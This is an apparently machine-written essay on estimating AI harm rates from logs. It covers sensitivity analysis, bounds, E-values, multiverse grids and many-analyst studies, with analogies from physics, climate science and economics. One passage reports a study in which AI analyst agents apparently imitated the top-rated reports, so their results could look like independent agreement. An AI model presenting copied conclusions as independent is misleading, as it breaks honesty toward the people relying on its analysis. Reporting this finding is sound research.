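Xenon experiments are far more sensitive than any of these and have found nothing that matches DAMA's signal. Comparing them with DAMA requires a model of how dark matter interacts with each material. Heikinheimo, Sassi and colleagues (2026), in *DAMA/LIBRA dark matter signal*, varied the type of interaction, the quenching factors and the spread of particle speeds, and could not reconcile the results. Testing with DAMA's own material, sodium iodide, replaces assumptions about dark matter with assumptions about crystals, so the two kinds of test support each other. SABRE will run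 another sodium iodide test in an Australian gold mine. A dark matter signal would still peak in June there, whereas a cycle caused by local seasons would probably change.

An AI developer could create a false cycle when analysing its own logs. Suppose the harm rate rises steadily by 4 per million conversations each month, for reasons unrelated to the developer's releases. The developer releases a new version every three months and compares each week's rate with the average for that version. Every version will seem to start 6 per million below its average and end 6 above it. The developer might conclude that users take three months to learn how to break each version, but a graph of the raw rate would show no drop on release days. Collecting more conversations would make the false pattern more statistically significant.

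### Temperatures from orbit

In the 1990s, satellite data seemed to contradict climate models. John Christy and Roy Spencer at the University of Alabama in Huntsville estimated the temperature of the lowest few kilometres of the atmosphere using readings from microwave sensors that American weather satellites had carried since late 1978. Their record showed cooling of 0.05°C per decade from 1979 to 1995, while ground thermometers showed warming of 0.13°C per decade. The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd writes in *The role of 'complex' empiricism in the debates about satellite data* (2012) that sceptics of global warming used the dispute to spread doubt about climate models.

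The satellites don't measure air temperature directly. Their sensors pick up microwaves from oxygen in a thick layer of air that reaches into the stratosphere, which was cooling. To remove the stratosphere's contribution, Christy and Spencer combined views at different angles:

lower-air temperature = 4 × (average of steep views) − 3 × (average of slanted views).

In 1998, Frank Wentz and Matthias Schabel showed that this formula magnified a small error. Drag from the thin upper atmosphere makes satellites sink, and from a lower orbit the slanted views pass through less air and pick up more from the warmer layers near the ground. The formula multiplies this false warming by −3, so a false warming of 0.04°C per decade would become a false cooling of 0.12°C per decade in the record if the steep views did not change. Wentz and Schabel's correction was about this size and changed the trend from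 −0.05°C to +0.07°C per decade. Christy and Spencer accepted that the satellites had sunk, but found other errors that partly offset the correction.

The time of day at which the satellites passed over each place also drifted. Suppose a satellite passes at 2 pm in its first year and at 5 pm ten years later, when the air is 0.3°C cooler. Its record will show 0.3°C of cooling even if the climate has not changed. Christy and Spencer had corrected for this drift, but in 2005 Carl Mears and Wentz found that the correction had the wrong sign in the tropics. Fixing it raised Christy and Spencer's global trend from about 0.09°C to 0.12°C per decade. Mears and Wentz's own estimate was 0.19°C per decade.

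People had presented the satellite record as plain observation that could test climate models. Mears and Wentz then used a climate model to calculate how temperature changes during the day, so one version of the record relied on a model. Testing climate models against that version was not circular, because a model can simulate the daily temperature cycle correctly and still get trends over decades wrong. But it did assume that the model's daily cycle was accurate, and that had to be checked.

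Lloyd calls the two sides' attitudes to data "simple" and "complex" empiricism. In *The debates about satellite MSU data and climate models*, she describes how Christy, Spencer and their colleagues often cited weather balloons as independent confirmation of their satellite record. The complex empiricists thought the balloon data needed interpretation and correction too. They had good reason, because sunlight warmed the sensors on early balloons more than those on later designs, so daytime readings showed too little warming over the years. The two records may have agreed partly because both contained false cooling.

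Lloyd also discusses a 2008 paper in which David Douglass, Christy and two others claimed that satellite and balloon data showed the climate models were wrong. They compared the observed tropical trend with the average of 22 climate models, allowing a margin of two standard errors of that average. This margin shrinks as more models are averaged, but the real climate is a single case with its own natural variation. If it behaved like another model from the same set, it would still fail this test about two-thirds of the time. Benjamin Santer and colleagues replied that the disagreement was mostly not significant once they allowed for such variation.

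The corrections only partly vindicated the climate models, which on average still simulate faster warming in the tropical atmosphere than the satellite records show. But they improved the satellite data as evidence. Other researchers could make these corrections because they had access to the original readings.

Logs can drift in the same way. Suppose a developer labels one hour of traffic a day, and a scheduling fault gradually moves that hour from the afternoon to late evening. If late-evening conversations are harmful twice as often as afternoon ones, the measured harm rate will double even though neither the AI system nor its users have changed. A second detector won't reveal the error if it uses the same sample. As with the satellites, someone can correct the error later only if the developer has kept the raw conversations and their sampling times.

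### Climate sensitivity from past warming

Researchers have also tried to estimate future warming from observations instead of simulations. They want to know the climate sensitivity, which is how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. As the planet warms, it sends more heat into space, and the feedback strength λ is the extra heat lost per degree of warming. It can be estimated as

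λ = (heating from greenhouse gases and other causes − heat still going into the oceans) / warming so far.

The climate sensitivity is then the heating from doubled carbon dioxide divided by λ. In 2013, Alexander Otto and colleagues used a warming of 0.75°C, a heating of 1.95 watts per square metre and a heat uptake of 0.65. This gives a λ of about 1.7. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.44 watts per square metre, so the estimated sensitivity is 2.0°C, towards the lower end of climate model predictions.

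The calculation assumes that λ stays constant as the planet warms. But λ depends on where the warming happens, because clouds respond differently in different places. So far, the western tropical Pacific has warmed more than the eastern part, which seems to have helped produce low clouds that reflect sunlight. If the eastern Pacific catches up, λ should fall. If λ fell by a third, the same observations would imply a sensitivity of 3°C.

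In 2017, Kyle Armour used climate models to estimate how λ would change, and raised the best estimate from about 2°C to 2.9°C. Nicholas Lewis and Judith Curry, who have produced some of the lowest estimates from observations, dispute the size of this effect. Either way, the original estimate relied on the modelling assumption that λ was constant, which is harder to notice than a simulation with thousands of lines of code. A developer makes a similar assumption when it divides last year's extra harm by last year's extra users and applies the result to the next hundred million people.

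### Measurement without theory

In 1946, the economists Arthur Burns and Wesley Mitchell published *Measuring Business Cycles*, a study of hundreds of statistical series on prices, production and other economic activity. They wanted to find out what happened in booms and recessions before choosing a theory to explain them. They divided each cycle into nine stages and expressed each figure as a percentage of the average for its cycle. Like the DAMA team's subtraction, this leaves any steady growth within a cycle in the results, but Burns and Mitchell left it there deliberately.

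Tjalling Koopmans attacked Burns and Mitchell's book in 1947 in a review called "Measurement Without Theory". He argued that choosing which of countless economic series to measure already requires ideas about what matters, so Burns and Mitchell had a theory without stating it. He added that the regularities they found couldn't predict the effects of a new policy without an account of how people make decisions. Rutledge Vining replied in 1949 that science has to discover hypotheses as well as test them. He thought Koopmans's theory, which started from individual consumers and firms, was not well enough established to dictate what economists should measure.

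An early test did not favour Koopmans's side. In 1951, Carl Christ compared forecasts from a system of economic equations with the assumption that next year's figures would equal this year's, and the equations did no better overall. OpenAI's simulated forecasts of misbehaviour also did not clearly beat an assumption of no change. The research institute that published Burns and Mitchell's work still dates American recessions with methods derived from theirs.

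Grouping AI conversation logs by similarity, as Anthropic's Clio does, can reveal harms that nobody thought to look for, and a developer shouldn't wait for a theory of its users before doing this. But the groups don't show what would happen if the developer changed its safeguards.

### When the policy changes, people change too

Robert Lucas developed Koopmans's second argument in a 1976 paper. He pointed out that people base their decisions partly on the policy they expect, so a relationship in past data may no longer hold when the policy changes.

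Suppose unemployment is 6% when people correctly predict inflation, and falls by half a point for every point by which inflation exceeds what they expect. Inflation has varied around 2% for years, and people have come to expect 2%. An economist who fits a line to the data will find

unemployment = 7 − 0.5 × inflation.

The line fits well, and a government might use it to conclude that 6% inflation would reduce unemployment to 4%. But once people expect 6% inflation, unemployment returns to 6%. A thousand more years of data under the old policy would make the line more precise but would not show that unemployment returns to 6%.

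American inflation and unemployment did rise together in the mid-1970s, which many economists took as support for Lucas, although oil prices also played a part. It is less clear how often his argument matters in practice. In their 1995 paper "The Lucas Critique in Practice: Theory Without Measurement", Neil Ericsson and John Irons reviewed studies that cited the argument and found little evidence that it had explained actual failures.

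An AI developer faces the same problem when it uses logs to predict the effect of a stricter policy. Suppose one refused user in ten rewords the request, and half of the reworded requests succeed. The developer might expect rewording to undo only 5% of the benefit of refusing more requests. But if refusals become common and half of refused users learn to reword, with the same success rate, the loss will be 25%. The old logs can't show how many users would learn to reword, but a trial of the new policy might.

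### What a lottery can show

Many economists responded to such problems by looking for better experiments instead of better theories. Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke defended this approach in a 2010 article, "The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics". They favoured studies in which people received a treatment at random, or nearly so.

Angrist's own study of military service shows how this works. During the Vietnam War, the US government used a lottery of birthdays to decide which men it could draft. Among white men born in 1950, those with draftable numbers earned about $436 less in 1981 than the others. They were also 15.9 percentage points more likely to have served. If the lottery affected earnings only through military service, then

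effect of serving = −$436 / 0.159 ≈ −$2,740 a year.

This estimate assumes that the lottery affected earnings only through military service, though it needs no theory of how men choose careers. Michael Keane, who defends the use of explicit economic theory, argued in 2010 that such studies rest on assumptions just as theory-based studies do. For example, some men with draftable numbers may have stayed in college to avoid service. If this raised the average earnings of the whole draftable group by $100, the estimated cost of serving would be $536 / 0.159, or about $3,370. The $100 error changes the estimate by more than $600 because it is divided by 0.159, the share of men whose service depended on the lottery.

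Keane's argument shows that lottery studies depend on assumptions too, but they make fewer of them, and critics can see them and look for evidence against them. For example, officials did not mix the capsules properly in the first draft lottery, which covered men born in 1950, and men with birthdays late in the year got too many low numbers. Statisticians soon noticed because they knew how a fair lottery should turn out. A mistaken assumption in a large system of equations can be much harder to find.

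Robert LaLonde had provided strong evidence for this view in 1986. He took a randomised trial of a job training programme, replaced its control group with people from national surveys, and tried to recover the trial's result with standard statistical models. The estimates varied widely, some had the wrong sign, and without the trial nobody could have known which to believe.

Theory is still necessary for questions about things nobody has tried. Before the BART rail system opened in the San Francisco area, no lottery could have measured how many commuters would use it. Daniel McFadden and his colleagues instead modelled how commuters chose between cars and buses, and used the model to predict that 6.3% would use BART. The official forecast was 15%, and the actual figure was 6.2%. McFadden admitted that such accuracy was partly luck.

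AI developers can run trials more easily than economists can. A randomised trial of a new safeguard needs no model of who the users are or why they ask for harmful things, although detector errors and jailbreaks shared between users can still distort the comparison. The trial also does not establish whether the safeguard would work as well a year later, or on an AI system with abilities that users have not yet tried.

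### Repeating the measurement

In the physics dispute, unlike the others and any dispute over AI logs, experiments run in different places and years should be measuring the same thing. Italy, Spain and South Korea all move through the same part of the galaxy, and nobody expects the dark matter there to change much in 25 years. If the DAMA team is right about dark matter, an experiment that responds in the same way should find the same cycle, so the results from ANAIS-112 and COSINE-100 count against the team's claim.

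A failed repetition is harder to interpret when it concerns an AI system. Suppose a developer reports a harm rate of 0.1%, and an auditor measures 0.03% six months later. The developer's estimate may have been wrong, but the developer may also have updated the system, or the people most at risk may have stopped using it. Most AI systems also stay in use for far less time than the 25 years of the DAMA dispute.

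Developers can keep part of what they measure stable. If a developer stores the old version of its AI system with the logged conversations, a second team can generate the replies again and label them with a different detector. Unlike developers, climate scientists can only reanalyse old satellite readings, because they can't recreate the conditions that produced them. But the stored conversations still come from the people who used the system at the time, and nobody can reproduce how those people behaved before they learned that a jailbreak worked.

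## How can an analyst test how much a conclusion depends on the model?

An analyst who can't repeat a measurement can still recompute the estimate under different assumptions and see how much it changes. Statisticians call this sensitivity analysis.

In the invented log, a recall of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.05% give a corrected harm rate of 0.056%. Suppose the log covers only 70% of the AI system's traffic because the other users opted out, and the developer wants to claim that the harm rate across all traffic is below 0.1%.

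### Bounds for the missing traffic

The rate for all traffic is

overall rate = 0.7 × 0.056% + 0.3 × rate in the missing traffic.

The harmful share of all conversations is 0.039% if none of the missing conversations are harmful and about 30% if all of them are. Manski, who developed the modern theory of such worst-case bounds, shows that their width equals the share of outcomes that are missing, here 30 percentage points. A review of the theory, *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), calls worst-case bounds assumption-free. These bounds require no assumptions about the missing traffic, but they do depend on the 0.056% estimate for the observed conversations, and therefore on the detector's assumed error rates.

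According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried such bounds on surveys in the 1950s but abandoned them because the results were often too conservative. The bounds are even less helpful for questions of cause and effect. Suppose users choose whether to switch on a new safeguard. Nobody sees what would have happened to each user under the other setting, so the bounds on the safeguard's effect are always 100 percentage points wide and include zero.

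An analyst can make worst-case bounds more useful by adding assumptions one at a time. If the missing traffic is at most five times as harmful as the logged traffic, the upper bound falls from 30% to 0.12%. If the missing traffic is also at least as harmful as the logged traffic, which is plausible because people who want help with a crime may avoid being logged, the lower bound rises to 0.056%.

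An analyst can also narrow the range of possible rates by assuming that several groups share the same true rate. Manski imagines three clinicians whose patients' survival rates must lie between 40% and 70%, 20% and 60%, and 50% and 100%. If the true rate is the same for all three groups, it must be between 50% and 60%, where the three ranges overlap. A developer could do the same with countries. If the log covers 99.9% of one country's traffic, and the harm rate in that logged traffic is 0.05%, the country's overall rate must lie between 0.05% and 0.15%. If every country has the same rate, every other country's rate must lie in that range too. The data would refute that assumption if two countries' ranges did not overlap, but overlapping ranges would not confirm it.

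Better data on the missing cases would help more than assumptions. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) uses AI-generated measurements as extra information when outcomes are missing for reasons related to the outcomes. A developer might run its detector on opted-out conversations and count the flags without storing the text, if its privacy promises allow this.

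### How wrong must an assumption be?

The developer may not know the rate of harm in the missing traffic, but it can calculate how high that rate would have to be to make the claim false. This value is called a tipping point. The overall rate reaches 0.1% if the rate in the missing conversations is a little over three and a half times the rate in the logged ones. If the two rates are equal, the claim fails when recall is below about 0.5. It also fails when the false positive rate is below about 0.01%, because more of the flags would then be real.

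Readers can judge whether those values are plausible. But testing one assumption at a time can make a claim look more robust than it is, because several assumptions could be slightly wrong at once. For example, with a recall of 0.7, the missing traffic would need to be only 2.3 times as harmful to push the overall rate above 0.1%.

### The E-value

*Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* (VanderWeele and Ding, 2017) proposed a tipping point for causal claims. Suppose the AI system has an optional companion mode, and reviewers find 112 harmful conversations per 100,000 with the mode on and 56 per 100,000 with it off. The risk ratio, the first rate divided by the second, is 2. The mode may cause harm, or people already at higher risk may be more likely to choose it. Statisticians call a characteristic that affects both the choice and the outcome a confounder.

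Let a be the number of times more common the confounder is among companion users, and b the number of times more likely it makes a harmful conversation. The largest risk ratio that it could produce by itself is

a × b / (a + b − 1).

The E-value is the point at which a and b are equal and just large enough to explain the whole observed risk ratio, RR. Setting E² / (2E − 1) equal to RR and solving for E gives

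E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

For a risk ratio of 2, this is 2 + √2, or about 3.4. Loneliness, for example, could explain away the doubling if it were 3.4 times as common among companion users and made harm 3.4 times as likely. If one of these associations were weaker, the other would have to be stronger. Ratios of 3 and 4 would also be enough, as would 10 and 2.25.

To allow for chance, an analyst can also calculate the E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to "no effect". The interval for the companion mode runs from about 1.45 to 2.8, and the E-value for 1.45 is 2.3.

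A statistically significant result can have a low E-value. VanderWeele and Ding cite a study in which breastfed children had 0.80 times the risk of leukaemia, with a p-value below 0.001. The E-value is only 1.8 (the formula inverts ratios below 1), so the study gives strong evidence that breastfeeding and leukaemia are associated but much weaker evidence that breastfeeding protects children. This matters for AI logs because they are so large. In a hundred million conversations, a risk ratio of 1.05 would be highly significant, but its E-value is 1.3, so a fairly weak confounder could explain it.

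The theory comes from Ding and VanderWeele's *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2016). MacLehose, Ahern and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of Making Assumptions in Bias Analysis*, point out that the method uses only some of the quantities that determine the bias. For a yes-or-no confounder, it leaves out how common the confounder is. The formula gives the worst case, in which every companion user is lonely. If only half of them were, the same two associations of 3.4 would produce a risk ratio of 1.6, which is not enough to explain the doubling. An analyst who knows roughly how common loneliness is can therefore do better than an E-value.

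No E-value is large enough to be safe in every case. In *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, VanderWeele and Mathur (2020) say that even a large one is poor evidence if several important confounders are missing. They also suspect that researchers mainly report E-values that are reassuring. Of 87 articles in one review, 33 gave the E-value for the estimate but not for its confidence interval.

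E-values also don't account for measurement errors, selection or missing data, which may be larger problems for AI logs than confounding. If the detector wrongly flagged affectionate role-play as harmful, the companion mode could have twice as many flags without causing any harm or attracting riskier users.

### A grid of 27 estimates

An analyst can try every defensible combination of assumptions instead of changing one at a time. The psychologist Sara Steegen and her colleagues proposed this in 2016 and called it multiverse analysis. They reran an analysis on every version of a data set that reasonable processing choices could produce. Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson developed a similar method, the specification curve, in which each combination of choices is a specification. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) describes how the curve sorts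 the estimates from lowest to highest and shows the choices behind each.

Suppose there is little evidence about the invented detector, so that three values of recall and three false positive rates are all defensible. The missing 30% of traffic may be as harmful as the rest, three times as harmful or five times as harmful. The flagged rate stays at 0.1%. The 27 combinations give these overall harm rates:

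| Recall | False positive rate | Missing traffic equally harmful | 3 times | 5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.02% | 0.089% | 0.142% | 0.196% |
| 0.9 | 0.05% | 0.056% | 0.089% | 0.122% |
| 0.9 | 0.08% | 0.022% | 0.036% | 0.049% |
| 0.7 | 0.02% | 0.114% | 0.183% | 0.252% |
| 0.7 | 0.05% | 0.071% | 0.114% | 0.157% |
| 0.7 | 0.08% | 0.029% | 0.046% | 0.063% |
| 0.5 | 0.02% | 0.160% | 0.256% | 0.352% |
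| 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.100% | 0.160% | 0.220% |
| 0.5 | 0.08% | 0.040% | 0.064% | 0.088% |

The highest estimate is 16 times the lowest. The false positive rate makes the most difference. Varying it across its range changes the estimate by a factor of four, compared with 2.2 for the missing traffic and 1.8 for recall. On a specification curve, eight of the nine lowest estimates would come from a false positive rate of 0.08%.

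This ranking depends on the ranges the analyst chose. If she could narrow the false positive rate to between 0.04% and 0.06%, varying it would change the estimate by a factor of only 1.5, the smallest effect of the three. She can therefore use the grid to help decide which evidence to collect next. For example, if people checked every flag, she could remove the false positive rate from the grid, and the highest estimate would be four times the lowest instead of 16 times.

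Some combinations in the grid may be impossible. A stricter detector usually raises fewer false alarms but misses more harm, so a recall of 0.9 might never occur with a false positive rate of 0.02%. *More Papers, Not More Output* (2026), a study of researchers' careers, has a similar trade-off in matching papers to authors, and its multiverse varies the balance between finding all of a person's papers and excluding other people's. The developer could similarly rerun its detector at several settings and count the flags at each.

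A grid can also miss the most important choice by holding it fixed. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) reanalysed an earlier study and found that few of the combinations it tried gave results similar to the original. The treatment of time strongly influenced the outcome. The invented grid holds the treatment of time fixed, since using any of its 27 estimates for next month assumes stationarity.

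### Counting, bounding and averaging

Thirteen of the 27 estimates (48%) are below 0.1%, but this share is not the probability that the developer's claim is true, because it depends on which values the analyst included in the grid. Adding false positive rates of 0.07% and 0.09% would increase the share without giving her any new evidence.

*IPMAN* (2026), a paper on how to plot multiverse results, describes a dispute over this issue. Ganslmeier and Vlandas ran 3.6 billion specifications on questions in political science, and their results seemed to show that the field's findings were not robust. *IPMAN* distinguishes an "estimate-centric" reading of such results from a "specification-centric" one and says that most scholars favour the second. In the invented grid, those scholars would care more about which choices change the answer than about how many estimates fall on each side of 0.1%.

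The economist Edward Leamer proposed extreme bounds analysis, which reports only the smallest and largest estimates. In the grid, these are 0.022% and 0.352%. His 1983 article "Let's Take the Con Out of Econometrics" showed that the estimated effect of executions on murders depended heavily on which other variables an economist thought important. He thought a conclusion deserved trust if it held across a set of assumptions wide enough to be credible and the resulting range was narrow enough to be useful.

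A variable can fail an extreme bounds test because of a single odd regression. When Ross Levine and David Renelt applied the method to studies of economic growth in 1992, almost none of the supposed causes of growth passed. Xavier Sala-i-Martin objected to this strictness in his 1997 paper "I Just Ran Two Million Regressions" and looked at the whole distribution of estimates instead. By his standard, 22 of 59 variables passed.

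An analyst can also combine the estimates into one with Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model in proportion to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the data under that model. This works well when the models give the observed data different probabilities, because those that predicted it badly lose weight. But all 27 combinations in the grid imply the same flagged rate, so their relative weights after seeing the log are still those of the analyst's prior. Equal weights give an average of 0.121%. If she puts 80% of the weight on a false positive rate of 0.08% and divides the rest equally, the average is 0.070%.

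Averages can also look more accurate than they are. Climate scientists found that the average of several models' estimates was closer to observed climate change than the models were on average. Manski points out that this may be a matter of algebra, since

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the predictions.

Suppose the true rate is 10 harmful conversations per 100,000, and two models predict 12 and 14. Their squared errors are 4 and 16, which average 10. The average prediction is 13, with a squared error of 9. That is lower than the models' average squared error, as it always is when predictions differ, even though both models are too high and the one that predicted 12 is more accurate than the average prediction.

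Manski would keep all the credible models and choose the action with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the extra cost of having chosen wrongly. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million a year and would prevent every harmful conversation, each of which does $50 of damage. With 500 million conversations a year, the lowest estimate in the grid implies $5.5 million of damage and the highest implies $88 million. If the developer buys the safeguard and the low estimate is right, it wastes $14.5 million. If it doesn't and the high estimate is right, it loses $68 million more than it would have with the safeguard. It should therefore buy the safeguard, and it doesn't need to decide which estimate is correct. This rule also depends on which models are in the set, because the most extreme ones determine the answer.

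### Twenty-nine teams and one data set

The person who builds a grid decides what goes into it. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) instead left the modelling choices to 29 teams, with 61 analysts in total. They asked the teams whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. Every team had the same records of 2,053 players and 3,147 referees.

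The teams' estimates ranged from an odds ratio of 0.89, meaning slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players, to 2.93, or almost three times the odds. The median was 1.31. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant effect. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. The analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs and other analysts' ratings of their work explained little of the difference between estimates.

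Some of the differences between the teams' estimates arise because the question was ambiguous. A team could read it as asking whether dark-skinned players get more red cards, which calls for a simple comparison, or whether referees treat otherwise similar players differently, which requires adjusting for things like a player's position. When the question is restricted to discrimination by referees, 486 reasonable regressions on the same data give a median odds ratio of 1.28, with a standard deviation of 0.06, compared with 0.45 for the teams' estimates. An analyst can therefore mistake the effect of a vague question for model dependence. Teams asked to estimate "how often the chatbot causes harm" would presumably disagree for the same reason.

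But the 486 regressions could all be wrong in the same way. The data record games but not minutes played, so none of the regressions could adjust for playing time. An unrecorded factor with a correlation of only about 0.1 with skin tone and 0.05 with red cards would make the effect statistically insignificant.

Many-analyst studies are expensive. *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data* (Association for Psychological Science) reports that the organisers recommend specification curves or multiverse analysis to researchers who can't recruit so many people. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, used AI agents in place of human analysts. They modelled their experiment on a finance study that had used 343 researchers and about 27 person-years of work. In their version, 150 agents tested six hypotheses about a stock-market fund in about 25 hours, at a cost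 of $1,558.

The agents disagreed too, mostly because of a few choices. For trading volume, whether an agent counted dollars or shares explained 95% of the variation in estimated growth. The agents tried fewer methods than people had, so a developer that relied on them might underestimate the disagreement. Reviewing each other's work hardly changed the spread of their results. The spread shrank sharply after the agents saw the five top-rated reports, but Gao and Xiao think the agents were largely imitating those reports. Someone who saw only the final results might have thought the agents had reached agreement independently.

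### Bad models in the grid

If a grid includes bad models, a sound conclusion can look fragile. Gao and Xiao therefore used one agent to list the possible choices for a published study and a separate agent to reject invalid ones before anyone calculated an estimate. They applied this method to ten studies from a management journal, producing 1,755 estimates. Effects mostly kept their published direction but often lost statistical significance. Five of the ten papers described a result as robust when their own data did not support this.

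In three papers, the agent rejected the study's own main choice as invalid. It may have been right, but a grid that leaves out the original analysis is partly a test of the agent's judgment. Screening shifts the dispute from results to methods, which is an improvement if people settle it before they know which results each method produces.

*Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* mentions another approach, filtering models by how well they predict data. This would remove a badly fitting curve but keep all 27 combinations in the invented grid.

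Grids can also leave out the correct model. An analyst choosing defensible values for the recall of Anthropic's bioweapon classifier is unlikely to have included zero, which was its actual recall while it was switched off. The worst-case priors of conservative Bayesian inference can also leave out the truth if one of the engineer's stated beliefs is wrong.

### When models agree

The biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that scientists can learn from models they know to be false. He reasoned that if several models make different simplifications and still give the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

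Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober questioned in 1993 whether agreement between models supports a conclusion. If one of the models is known to be true, anything they all imply must be true. But usually nobody knows whether one is true, and the models may agree because they share a false assumption. It is also hard to say what makes two models independent. Wendy Parker applied similar reasoning to climate models in 2011. She argued that agreement gives special support to a prediction only under certain conditions, such as at least one of the models being likely to be right about it, and that scientists had generally not shown these conditions to hold. Manski notes that the models in a climate comparison usually depend on which teams choose to take part, so they aren't a sample of all the ways the climate could work.

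Elisabeth Lloyd, the philosopher who wrote about the satellite dispute, has defended treating agreement between models as evidence. Climate models differ in many details but share core physics about greenhouse gases, which independent evidence also supports. If varied models with this core all reproduce past warming, she thinks their success is further evidence for the core.

An analyst who compares several models still needs separate evidence for the assumptions they share. Suppose five analysts forecast next month's harm rate with a straight line, a curve and three machine-learning methods, and all get about 0.056%. Their agreement is good evidence that the mathematical form hardly matters. But if all five assumed stationarity, their agreement is not evidence that the rate will stay the same. Testing that would require building a forecast without the assumption or checking the forecasts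 against what happens, as OpenAI did after its releases. Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods have different weaknesses, as police records and insurance claims do for driverless cars.

### What to publish with a harm rate

An outsider can't run any of these tests on a single percentage. Anthropic's researchers checked the screening and the ratings behind their figure of 0.076%, but the results of those checks don't give a false positive rate for severe cases, which the grid would need. A published harm rate should come with at least the following:

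- the exact target quantity, and the guide that reviewers used to label harm;
- how the developer drew the sample, the chance of selection for each kind of record, and how much traffic it left out and why;
- the number of records flagged, and the counts of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections in a labelled sample, along with how often reviewers disagreed;
- the flagged rate week by week, with the dates of changes to the AI system, its safeguards or the detector;
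- the assumptions behind the headline figure, the alternatives the developer tried, and the result under each, including the ones that look worse.

Counts are more useful than percentages because they also let readers calculate how uncertain the percentages are. Suppose the developer reports that its detector caught 45 of 50 harmful conversations and wrongly flagged 5 of 10,000 harmless ones. The 95% interval for recall runs from 0.78 to 0.97, so an outsider could drop the 0.5 and 0.7 rows from the grid. The interval for the false positive rate runs from 0.016% to 0.117%, which is wide enough that every flag could be a false alarm, so the outsider would know to ask for more labels. The developer can report these counts without publishing anyone's conversations.

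Current guidance on probabilistic risk assessment for AI covers part of this. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) adapt a method from reactor engineering to general-purpose AI systems. They criticise existing assessments for often relying on undocumented assumptions, and well-known frameworks, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for concentrating on an organisation's procedures instead of quantifying risk. Under their own framework, assessors record the evidence, assumptions and reasoning behind each estimate. An outsider could use this record to choose which assumptions to vary, but would still need the counts to calculate the results. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission goes further in its guidance for reactors, telling analysts to test their key assumptions with sensitivity analyses.

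Wisakanto and colleagues recommend placing each risk in a broad band, such as a power of ten, rather than giving a precise probability, because data on the worst harms are often scarce. This avoids false precision, but the band can still depend on the model. In the invented grid, 13 estimates fall between 0.01% and 0.1% and the other 14 between 0.1% and 1%, so two assessors with the same log could put the same AI system in different bands.
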